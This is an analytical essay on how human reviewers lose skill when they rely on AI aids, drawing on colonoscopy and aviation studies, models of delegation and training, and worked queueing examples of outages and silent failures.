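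This agrees with a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy decay faster than physical ones. Case review is almost entirely cognitive and depends on accuracy, so it seems more vulnerable to decay. An endoscopist's skill is both physical and cognitive. Someone might steer the camera as well as ever while getting worse at recognising a flat polyp, and a supervisor who watched only the steering wouldn't notice the decline.

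But the meta-analysis covers periods of disuse, and many reviewers who use an aid keep practising. A radiologist who reads every scan with the aid's marks on it still searches images all day. A reviewer whose aid closes most cases alone comes much closer to disuse. Two reviewers with equally accurate aids may therefore face very different risks of losing skill.

Recent practice also seems to matter more than a long career. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots hand-fly a precision approach, which is a landing approach along a set path. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school. A 2010 simulator study also linked manual handling to recent flying.

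These are correlations, and pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it or enjoy it, which could explain part of their better performance. Still, the finding weakens the argument that decades of experience should have protected the Polish endoscopists. It also suggests why they might not have lost real skill, since almost half of their counted procedures after the aid was introduced were unaided, which gave them regular practice.

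### People who learn with the aid

The effect on newcomers is harder to measure, because a study has to establish what they would have learned without the aid. In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate was unchanged between the first and last phases, although their average procedure in the last phase came 17 months after their average procedure in the first. The aid may have kept them from improving over that time. An unchanged rate may also be normal, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after an initial 300 colonoscopies. The Norwegian study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group of newcomers who never had the aid.

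*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with an AI aid with three who had trained without one, all at the same Polish centre. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies to complete the training. The study looked at each person's first 1,000 colonoscopies without the aid.

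| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical inspection time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sessile lesions are flatter growths that are harder to see. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for advanced adenomas. The aid came from the same product line as the one in Budzyń and colleagues' study, but the apparent effects on experienced endoscopists and on trainees went in opposite directions.

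Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the aid works like a mentor. It gives immediate feedback, and its frequent false alarms may train people to inspect the bowel more carefully. The longer inspections fit this idea, although 38% of the data on inspection time were missing. If this explanation is right, people learned a habit from the aid and kept it after they stopped using the aid, the reverse of what may have happened to the veterans.

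The result is much less certain than 6,000 patients would suggest, because it depends on only six endoscopists. Detection rates vary widely between people who had the same training. If trainees' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which is plausible given the spread among the inexperienced Norwegians, the difference between the averages of two groups of three has a standard error of

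6 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.9 points.

A gap of about 5 points would therefore be quite ordinary even if the type of training made no difference. The trainees also had several mentors, whose teaching may have differed. The study has no data on how well the trainees detected adenomas during training. It does show that people can train with an aid and then work well without it, since all six met the minimum standard.

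Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment closer to code review, on people learning a programming library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Gan and Gan, AI assistance affected learning, and the outcomes varied with how people interacted with the assistant. This is plausible, because someone who copies a working answer gets no practice in finding one, while someone who asks why their own attempt failed may learn faster than they would alone. The experiment tested people learning something new, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose the ability to review code.

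*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, from the limbic, describes an editorial published with the American colonoscopy study. The editorial warns that an aid could act as a crutch, hiding a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the aid away, and calls the balance of risk and benefit for trainees uncertain. That is fair on present evidence, because the only study here with a suitable comparison group favours training with AI but is too small to settle the question.

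### Who is at risk and how soon

Among these colonoscopy studies, only the Polish one reported a drop in unaided detection. The drop occurred within about three months in highly experienced endoscopists, which suggests that experience may not protect against losing skill. Sánchez classes this result as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. It is also unclear which experienced endoscopists are most at risk. In Poland, detection fell most at the centres with the highest rates, while in Japan the strongest endoscopists continued to improve.

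No study gives a reliable time after which skill starts to fade. Three months is probably too short for much forgetting in people who still do the whole task regularly, so an early drop is more likely to come from changed habits or different patients. The Japanese results suggest that people who do a good share of their work unaided can maintain their performance for three years. None of the colonoscopy studies was long enough to rule out gradual loss over a longer period.

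These endoscopists also kept far more of their work than many reviewers would. Even with the aid on, they examined every patient themselves, and in Poland and Japan they regularly worked without it. A claims assessor whose aid closes 80% of claims and drafts a decision on the rest may almost never judge a claim unaided. That assessor is closer to Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over after months of monitoring, so the reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not apply. A newcomer in the same job could be at even greater risk, because the aid would close the easy claims that earlier assessors learned on.

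## Models of how skill and delegation change together

In the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies, the day or the room largely determined whether an endoscopist worked with the aid. Many reviewers choose when to use one, and their choice may depend on their skill. Someone who does worse than the aid has a reason to delegate more. They then practise less and fall further behind, which gives them a stronger reason to delegate. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes this vicious circle in aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and come to prefer the automation.

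### One long-run outcome or two

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, express the feedback as two equations. Let s be a person's skill and a the aid's skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x be the share of cases that the person delegates. Skill changes according to

ds/dt = s(1 − s)·[(1 − x)(1 − s) − Δxs]

The first term in the square brackets is learning from the cases people do themselves, which slows as they approach perfection. The second is decay from the cases they delegate, and Δ sets its strength. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Reliance changes according to

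dx/dt = v·x(1 − x)·[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² is the person's average loss from errors, (1 − a)² is the aid's, and v is how quickly people adjust. People delegate more when the aid does better than they do and less when it does worse.

If a manager fixes x, only the first equation matters. Learning and decay balance when

s = (1 − x)/(1 − x + Δx).

With Δ = 2, the paper's default, skill settles at 0.54 when people delegate 30% of cases and at 0.11 when they delegate 80%. The starting level makes no difference, because people above the settling point lose more skill than they learn, and the reverse is true below it.

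When x, the share of cases a reviewer delegates, depends on the reviewer's skill, small differences can grow. Suppose two reviewers and their aid all have a skill of 0.5, so neither reviewer has a reason to change how much they delegate. Delegating exactly a third of their cases would hold their skill steady. One delegates 30%, gets slightly more practice than needed to stay at 0.5, and becomes better than the aid. That reviewer then delegates less and improves further, eventually reaching perfect skill and delegating nothing. The other delegates 40%, becomes worse than the aid, and eventually has no skill and delegates everything.

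Huang and Vishnoi prove that people can't cycle between the two outcomes forever, and that a single curve separates the starting points that lead to each. For any level of skill, the curve gives the share of work that a person can delegate without moving towards low skill. This share is smaller for less skilled people, so a newcomer can end up with low skill after delegating only a little. Experts can delegate more, but anyone with less than perfect skill will move towards low skill if they delegate enough.

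The extreme endpoints come from simplifying assumptions, such as that people learn nothing from delegated cases. If they also learn from the aid's work, the low outcome is higher. For example, if the aid's skill is 0.8 and this learning is as strong as the decay, people who delegate everything end with a skill of 0.4. The two outcomes also appear in variants with several skills or an aid that improves over time, although some of these results have been simulated but not proven.

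### Why a better aid can leave more people with low skill

Suppose the aid's skill in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A reviewer with a skill of 0.6 can now delegate at most 25% of cases without eventually losing their skill, and the limit is no higher for one with a skill of 0.5. The reviewer who started by delegating 30% would have reached perfect skill with the weaker aid but loses all skill with the better one. Their skill rises a little at first, because delegating 30% still leaves enough practice. But the aid is more skilled than they are, so they keep delegating more, and their skill starts to fall when the share gets close to a third.

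Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better aid never raises the safe share, and that from any starting point short of perfection, a good enough aid will cause the person to end up with low skill. People respond to how good they believe the aid is, so overestimating it has the same effect on their skill as a real improvement.

The loss also takes longer to appear when the aid is better. Someone who starts below the aid's level gets better results with it at first, but eventually does worse than they would have done without it. This happens no later than the point when practice alone would have brought them up to the aid's level. Someone who starts at 0.4 takes almost 15 times as long to reach 0.9 through practice as to reach 0.5. A trial of a very good aid could therefore end long before the harm appeared.

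This long-run loss depends heavily on assuming that anyone who keeps practising becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect aid. If people levelled off below the aid, they would never have a reason to delegate less. Everyone would end up delegating everything, and results would be better than without the aid, at least while the aid worked. The two-outcome result is therefore most relevant to tasks where good reviewers can still beat the aid, such as the bird-image task in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. For tasks where AI already outperforms experts, a single low-skill outcome seems more likely.

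*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches the same two outcomes with similar equations, adding social pressure to delegate when others do. In its simulations, average human skill stays above 0.80 while the aid's capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. The two models share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weak support for either.

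Park and colleagues also fit their model to data, but these fits don't test it. In each of four fields, including colonoscopy, they choose a decay rate that reproduces a single observed decline. One adjustable number can always match one observation, and they acknowledge that this leaves "zero degrees of freedom". They also fit mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, but many other things changed in schools over those years, including closures during the pandemic.

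Their claim that the loss of skill is nearly irreversible seems too strong even within the model. They estimate that recovery takes about 100 divided by the learning rate, because people with almost no skill learn slowly. But if the aid disappears completely, their equation takes skill from zero to one half in about 4.6 divided by the learning rate, roughly as long as the climb from one half to 0.99. In the model, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating.

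### What it costs to keep people practising

Huang and Vishnoi's reviewer adjusts to recent results and doesn't plan ahead. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, give the decision to a firm that considers two periods. The firm chooses engagement, h, which runs from 0 (the aid works alone) to 1 (the worker is fully involved). The aid fails with probability π, and the worker then does the task alone. When the aid works, output is

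a + δh(s − a)

where δ measures how much the worker's involvement changes the result. If the worker is less skilled than the aid, involving them lowers output. With a = 0.9, s = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, full engagement cuts output from 0.90 to 0.75.

In return, the worker learns. Skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π)·[h(φπ + γ) − γ]·(a − s)

where φ is the strength of learning and γ is the strength of erosion. Full engagement cancels the erosion, so the worker closes a share φπ(1 − π) of the gap to the aid, the most that is possible in one period. The product π(1 − π) reflects an assumption that people need both good output to learn from and failures to practise on. If the aid fails half the time, the largest share is 0.25φ. If it is 99% reliable, the share is 0.0099φ, about a twenty-fifth as much.

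Two of the paper's figures use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. With those values, the two aids compare as follows.

| | 50% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed per period with full engagement | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap added per period with no engagement | 15% | 30% |
| Engagement needed to keep skill level | 55% | 98% |

With the more reliable aid, the firm would have to involve the worker almost fully just to prevent a decline.

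These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people learn. Singh and colleagues also try other versions of the model, two of which give very different results.

| People learn from | Largest share closed, 50% reliable | Largest share closed, 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Good output and failures together | 0.25φ | 0.0099φ |
| Failures only | 0.50φ | 0.01φ |
| Good output only | 0.50φ | 0.99φ |

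If people learn mostly by seeing good work, they learn more from a more reliable aid. Orzeszko and colleagues' suggestion that an aid acts like a mentor fits this version best. Oddly, the main version also implies that a worker whose aid almost never works learns almost nothing, even though they do nearly every case themselves. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, that worker would learn fastest.

The formula applies only to workers below the aid's level. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above that level keeps their skill however little they practise, so their model can't represent an expert who gets worse after relying on a weaker aid. The model also covers only failures that people notice, such as an outage or an output that fails a check. When an aid wrongly approves a claim and nobody notices, the reviewer gets no practice from the mistake.

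A firm that expects to keep its workers gains from engagement only if the aid later fails and their skill is needed. In the paper's numerical example, the firm engages no workers below the aid's level if it expects the next period's aid to fail less than about 10% of the time. Very reliable aids therefore give the firm little reason to pay for skill, which they also make expensive to maintain. A less reliable aid can make engagement worthwhile, and the firm then concentrates on its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose added skill raises wages least.

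Competition for workers can reverse this priority. If firms pay the same market wage, they can attract people by offering jobs that build skill. This favours workers just below the aid's level, for whom extra skill is worth more and engagement reduces output less. But trained workers can also leave. When workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, competition reduces a firm's investment in their skill. In one of the paper's examples, only one of two identical firms trains its workers, and the other earns more per worker (7.73, compared with 7.47).

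A firm that plans ahead may still fail to protect skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises a model by Caosun and Aral in which workers end up worse off than they would be without AI. This happens when the decision-maker plans over a shorter period than the worker's career, or when the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker.

### How lost skill can overload a queue

Neither model includes a queue, and Bartolucci and Vivo hold the reviewer's skill fixed. The following illustration, with invented numbers that come from none of these papers, puts the two together. A team checks every draft for half an hour (r = 0.5), and the chance that an error escapes is 0.4e^(−κr), where κ is the reviewers' skill at finding errors. An escaped error takes 2.33 hours to correct on average. As before, human time per case is the checking time plus the expected rework:

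0.5 + 0.4e^(−0.5κ) × 2.33.

Cases arrive at 0.95 per hour, the team's capacity is 1, and handling a case manually takes an hour. For the waits below, correction times are assumed to vary as much as they do in Bartolucci and Vivo's worked example.

| Checking skill, κ | Errors that escape | Human hours per case | Utilisation | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
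| 1.5 | 18.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 8.8 |
| 1.25 | 21.4% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 1 | 24.3% | 1.07 | 1.01 | no limit |

Halving the checking skill makes a stable queue unstable, even though the aid and the number of cases stay the same. Losing the first quarter of the skill more than doubles the wait, although it raises human time per case by only about 12%. At κ = 1, the backlog grows by only about half an hour of work in a 40-hour week.

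Delegation now takes more human time than manual work, but returning to manual work would help only if a manual case still took an hour. People who have become worse at finding errors may also have become slower at doing the work themselves, and if a manual case took even 6% longer, the manual queue would be unstable too.

The team could also stop checking. At κ = 1, even the first minute of checking prevents less than a minute of rework, so passing every draft unread would cut human time to 0.93 hours per case and make the queue stable again. A manager who watched only the backlog would see an improvement, but 40% of drafts would then contain an uncaught error, and the reviewers would lose the practice that might have restored their skill.

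How far κ would fall in practice is uncertain. Huang and Vishnoi assume that a reviewer gets no practice from a delegated case, but a reviewer who checks a draft carefully is still practising the skill that κ measures. The example is therefore a greater concern for a team that skims drafts or approves them by default than for one that still examines each case.

### Which predictions still lack data

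Some studies support parts of the feedback loop. In experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved results at first, but when the help ended, performance dropped sharply and people gave up sooner. These effects appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes of help, so they probably reflect changed effort more than forgotten skill, and the experiments can't show whether people later settle into one outcome or two.

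*Competitive and Complementary Tools* cites longer-term research on satellite navigation, in which people's spatial memory declined over three years in proportion to how much they used navigation devices. This supports the idea that delegation reduces skill. But the heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which is some evidence against the other half of the loop, that people with less skill delegate more.

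Evidence on how people adjust their reliance is also mixed. Snyder and colleagues' participants followed a better algorithm more often, as the reliance equation predicts. But participants in Fügener and colleagues' experiments were poor at judging which hard images to delegate. If people are equally bad at comparing their overall performance with the aid's, their reliance may drift for reasons unrelated to skill.

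Delegation doesn't always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, possibly because teachers limited when students could use calculators. Such limits would make x closer to a fixed share than a free choice. Students may also have learned from having more time for the harder parts of a problem.

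Testing the two-outcome result directly would require following people who are free to choose how much they delegate, and testing them regularly without the aid. *The Cognitive Divergence* (March 2026) reported that no study had tracked the same people's attention or writing ability through several years of AI use. The Japanese colonoscopy study covered three years, but whether its endoscopists had the aid depended largely on the room they worked in.

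Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from work records. The share of delegated cases gives x, and the aid's results alone give a. Skill has to come from randomly chosen cases that people do unaided, because the cases they choose to keep may be unusually easy. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have applied the method only to made-up data with four periods of 50 tasks. They list results that would count against the model:

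- A person's starting position relative to the estimated boundary doesn't predict their later unaided performance.
- Early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled.
- A better aid doesn't reduce the share that people can safely delegate.

An experiment could test the second of these by making a random half of new reviewers work unaided for their first few months, then letting everyone choose whether to delegate. If the model is right, some reviewers near the boundary should still differ widely in skill years later. If the two groups become alike even near the boundary, a model with one outcome would explain the results better.

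Testing Singh and colleagues' learning formula would require a different experiment, in which trainees use the same aid with planned outages on 1%, 10% or 50% of cases and then work without it. If trainees with 1% outages learned as much as those with 50%, the formula would be wrong for that task. In the queue example, a team could plant known errors in a sample of drafts each year and record how many its reviewers find in a fixed time. If that number stayed the same while the team delegated most of its work, a longer queue would not be due to a decline in the reviewers' checking skill.

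## What happens to the queue when the automation fails

An aid can stop working in a morning, whereas a team may have years to notice its reviewers losing skill. In an announced outage, such as a server fault, everyone knows the aid has stopped, and its cases go back to people, filling the queue at once. In a silent failure, the aid keeps deciding cases but gets more of them wrong, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods or a clinic has bought a new scanner. The queue can still look healthy for weeks.

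### A five-day outage

During an outage, the delegated cases return to human reviewers, who may not know the cases' recent history and may have become worse at deciding them. Either problem would slow their reviews while the returned cases lengthen the queue.

Suppose 100 cases arrive each working day, and each would take a person the same time to review. The aid clears 60 and the reviewers get the other 40. They can handle 50 a day, so their utilisation is 0.80. If the aid stops for five working days, all 100 daily cases go to the reviewers, and the backlog grows by 50 a day to 250. When the aid comes back, the reviewers can clear only 10 old cases a day on top of the 40 new ones.

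| Cases the reviewers finish | Backlog when the aid returns | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a day throughout | 250 | 25 |
| 40 a day during the outage, then 50 | 300 | 30 |
| 40 a day during the outage, rising evenly to 50 over the next ten days | 300 | 35 |
| 40 a day from then on | 300 | never |

In the last row, the reviewers finish 40 cases a day and 40 new ones arrive, so they never reach the old ones.

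More generally, if λ cases arrive each day, people can handle C and normally get h, then each day of outage takes

(λ − C) / (C − h)

days to clear. That is 50/10, or 5, in the example. If the manager had trimmed the team's capacity from 50 to 45, utilisation would have been a reasonable-looking 0.89 on normal days, but each day of outage would take 11 days to clear.

The total delay grows faster than the length of the outage. A five-day outage adds 3,750 case-days of waiting across all cases, and a ten-day outage adds four times as much, because the backlog doubles in both size and duration. The 20% loss of output during the five-day outage raises its total by 40%, to 5,250 case-days.

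Assuming all cases take equally long to review probably overstates the outage's effect, since aids tend to handle the easy cases. In the German screening study, scans tagged "normal" took 58% as long to read as the others. With that ratio, the five-day outage would leave half as much work, and the team would clear it in 12 or 13 days.

The example also assumes that reviewers work through the whole backlog themselves. If the aid can process waiting cases when it returns, and the backlog has the usual mix, it would clear 150 of the 250 and leave reviewers ten days of work. They could do better by spending each day of the outage on the 40 cases that would have come to them anyway, plus ten others, because the aid could then clear everything left over. But someone would have to recognise those 40 cases without the aid's risk scores, and the others would have to be able to wait. This could work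 for routine mammograms, which can usually wait a week, but not for fraud checks on payments due today.

### What reviewers have lost touch with

Reviewers are slower partly because they lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This is different from skill. Even a pilot who flies very well by hand has to find out the plane's height, speed and heading before taking over from an autopilot. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that people removed from direct control often respond to a malfunction more slowly, and may not know what to do once they notice it.

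Reviewers should have less to catch up on than pilots, because most of what they need is in the case file and they can read it before deciding. But some knowledge comes only from seeing many cases, such as which frauds are currently common or how the team has been treating a new kind of claim. An assessor who has seen only the hardest 40% of claims for a year may also have forgotten what an ordinary claim looks like, and send too many claims for investigation.

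Most of the evidence comes from work other than review. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 human-factors papers and found that people can lose knowledge of a process while automation runs it successfully, and then struggle to respond when the automation fails. They warn that this research mostly concerns people controlling physical systems, often in emergencies, so its findings don't carry over directly to office work.

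In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment on taking over from failed automation. Participants did a navigation task with advice from an expert system, at levels of automation ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. When the system failed, they had to decide alone. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. A later meta-analysis found a rank correlation of −0.84 between the amount of automation and performance after the failure, where −1 would mean that every increase in automation came with worse performance. Automation had the same correlation with situation awareness and none with workload. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people take in less when they passively watch a decision than when they make it.

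Kaber and Endsley's experiment tested ten levels of automation and gave a more complicated result. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at the centre. Depending on the level, the computer helped to monitor the boxes, propose a strategy, choose one or carry it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed all control back to the student for one minute at three random moments. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions about what was happening.

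When the automation was working, students handled the most boxes if they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of the research, reports that taking people out of carrying out the plans also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

But the students did not generally recover worse with more automation. In the same meta-analysis, the rank correlation between the two was 0.03, and situation awareness was better with more automation (0.60). In this task, which part of the work the computer took over mattered more than how much. A one-minute failure also measures only the shock of taking over, which a reviewer has time to recover from in a five-day outage.

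*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. One required them to enter readings from the affected equipment, and the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the support, students who had entered the readings approached problems in a more structured way. An aid that makes a claims assessor look up a few facts might leave them better prepared for an outage than one that presents a finished decision.

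### Whether more automation makes a failure worse

Human-factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

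| As automation increases | Average rank correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while it works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

The correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction but not the size of the change. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used statistically significant differences to rank the conditions in each experiment. A correlation of −0.34 could therefore come from small or large losses.

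The trade-off was sharpest in the six experiments where the higher degree of automation selected an action as well as analysing information. For a review team, the equivalent is roughly moving from an aid that gives each claim a risk score to one that recommends paying or refusing it. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they have had to come up with them.

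The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 has less evidence behind it than six experiments would suggest, because only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. One of these, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, notes that researchers had often recommended a medium degree of automation to keep people involved, but that the evidence was mixed. The meta-analysis doesn't find a safe middle level either. Each step up in automation seems to add some risk, with a larger increase when the aid starts choosing.

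Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it risky to predict one from the other.

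Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested something else. The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the computer support kept working. More support might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve and still leave them worse off if the support itself broke down. Wickens and colleagues had other objections too:

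- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off.
- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were.
- With only eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference.
- The operators' own ratings of being out of touch did follow the predicted pattern.

The objection about the valve seems the strongest. In a claims department, the equivalent of the stuck valve is a wave of unusual fraud that arrives while the aid is working properly, which is a very different problem from losing the aid. But the reply doesn't show that the effect exists among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still unresolved. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continues the dispute. It argues that a definition of automation failure can be too narrow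 as well as too broad, and gives three aviation incidents that a narrow definition doesn't fit.

This evidence gives a manager good reason to expect trouble when an aid that recommends decisions stops working, but no good way to predict how much. The 20% slowdown in the backlog example could be too high or too low for a particular team. A planned day without the aid would show the effect on that team better than any of these experiments.

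### When nobody notices the failure

In an outage, people at least know to start working differently. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot went dead, which had a less obvious effect, but only 5 of 216 where it slowly pushed the plane off course. Without a warning light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice a dead autopilot and 7 seconds to notice a drifting one. A warning light reduced the number of misses.

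Doing the work by hand can also make a failure easier to notice, though not always. In another study that Gawron summarises, people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored manually and under 40% when they supervised an automated system. Pilots supervising the system caught under 60%. But in a 1977 experiment with 15 professional pilots, the only failures that went unnoticed were on the part of the controls the pilot was flying by hand. One explanation is that manual work helps when it provides clues about the failure and leaves enough attention to use them. A reviewer who handles some ordinary cases each week might notice that a new type of fraud is common, but probably not if a long queue leaves no time to think.

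When people depend on an aid for warnings, its silence can mean that nothing is wrong or that the aid has failed. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of an airliner that took off from Detroit with its wing flaps wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and they didn't check the flaps themselves. An insurance assessor has the same problem with an unflagged claim, which may be sound or may have been missed by a broken fraud detector. Barshi borrows the phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" for this kind of automation, and wants designers to at least keep it from being silent.

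Better automation may make its failures harder for reviewers to handle. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which, as a system becomes more reliable, people become less aware of what it is doing and less able to take over.

A silent failure does not show in the queue at first, as with the content-moderation service that kept a fixed threshold. Suppose the aid in the outage example still clears 60 cases a day but starts getting five more of them wrong. People still receive 40 cases a day, and utilisation stays at 0.80. Each error comes back as a complaint 40 working days later and takes as much time as three ordinary cases.

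| Working days | What is happening | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | The aid makes 200 extra errors | none |
| 41–80 | The team has fixed the aid, but the errors come back | grows to 200 cases' worth of work |
| 81–100 | The rework has stopped | shrinks to none |

From day 41, the rework takes as much time as 15 ordinary cases a day, so the team has 55 cases' worth of work a day and can do 50. The queue grows only after the aid is working again, so a manager might blame the repair or the reviewers. If the aid had also become too lenient and cleared 70 cases a day, the queue would have looked better than usual during the first 40 days, with utilisation at 0.60.

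Many errors never return to the team. A fraudster whose claim gets paid won't complain, and a woman with a missed cancer may go to a different hospital. These errors don't lengthen the queue, although they may do more harm than the ones that return.

Discovering the failure creates more work. The aid closed 2,400 cases during the 40 days, and nobody knows which 200 contain the extra errors. Rechecking them all with the team's spare capacity of 10 cases a day would take 240 working days, and most of the errors would have come back by then anyway. The team may also have to work without the aid during the repair, since Wang and Rachev report that it usually takes hours to weeks to install a corrected model after detecting a drop in reliability. If the repair takes two working weeks, the silent failure is followed by a ten-day outage that leaves a backlog of 500 cases.

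Random checks on closed cases are the most direct way to notice the failure, but with small samples it takes a long time. Checking 2% of the aid's 60 daily decisions would turn up one of the extra errors about every ten working days, even if the person checking never missed one. A single error wouldn't prove much, because the aid was probably making a few before. Checking 10% would find one every two days, but it would use six of the ten extra cases the team has time to review each day.

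## How to keep reviewers able to work without the aid

Spare reviewing capacity is little use in an outage if reviewers can no longer find errors. Keeping that ability requires practice or training, which takes time or money while the aid is working. Gan and Gan model how much practice or training an organisation would choose to pay for, and find that it may choose less when its aid improves.

### Why a better aid can leave a weaker team

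In the model, a team detects errors using basic checks that anyone could do, the reviewers' trained skill, and the aid. These sources of evidence are independent, so their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = 0.25 + K + A

The 0.25 comes from the basic checks, K is the team's skill, and A is the aid's contribution, which drops to zero in an outage. The team wrongly flags 5% of sound cases throughout. It loses 15% of its skill each period, which the organisation can replace by paying for training or by leaving some routine work to people as practice. The organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and knows that unused skill fades, so if the team is weak, the organisation has deliberately chosen to let it be.

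The results below compare three aids, each of which has been working for a long time before it fails.

| Aid's contribution, A | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected with the aid | Detected when the aid first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would detect 12.6% of errors, so the team with the best aid has kept very little skill. The team recovers fairly well over ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once and, in this version of the model, training takes effect in the next period.

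Organisations with better aids maintain less reviewer skill because skill adds less to detection while the aid works. Raising K from 2 to 3 increases detection by about 12 percentage points without an aid, by 7.5 points with the weakest of the three aids, and by only 0.1 points with the strongest, which already catches nearly everything. Practice costs the same in each case, so the organisation with the strongest aid has its reviewers practise less.

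This isn't necessarily a mistake. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best aid misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest aid. During outages alone, it misses more than the other organisation, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

Singh and colleagues also found that a firm may invest less in skill as its aid improves, but in their model this happens because the aid fails less often. Gan and Gan give all three aids the same failure rate and change only how well they work between failures.

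Their result depends on diminishing returns, so each addition to d′² must raise detection by less than the one before. In the model, returns always diminish if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, but they can increase under a stricter limit. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one unit of skill raises detection from 3% to 11% without an aid, and from 11% to 20% with a very weak one (A = 1). The aid makes skill slightly more valuable here because few faulty cases look suspicious enough to pass such a strict cut-off on only one source of evidence. However, an aid that weak would be of little use. If the aid and the basic checks together detect at least half of the errors, improving the aid reduces the value of skill at any false-alarm rate.

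The other important assumption is that skill and the aid supply separate evidence of the same kind. If the aid instead gives experts information only they can interpret, it could make their skill more valuable, and an organisation would have reason to keep more of it.

The figures are invented, and the aid in the example is unavailable in a fifth of all periods, which few services would tolerate. The organisation would have even less reason to provide practice if the aid failed less often or if others bore some of the harm. With the middle aid, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the aid first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

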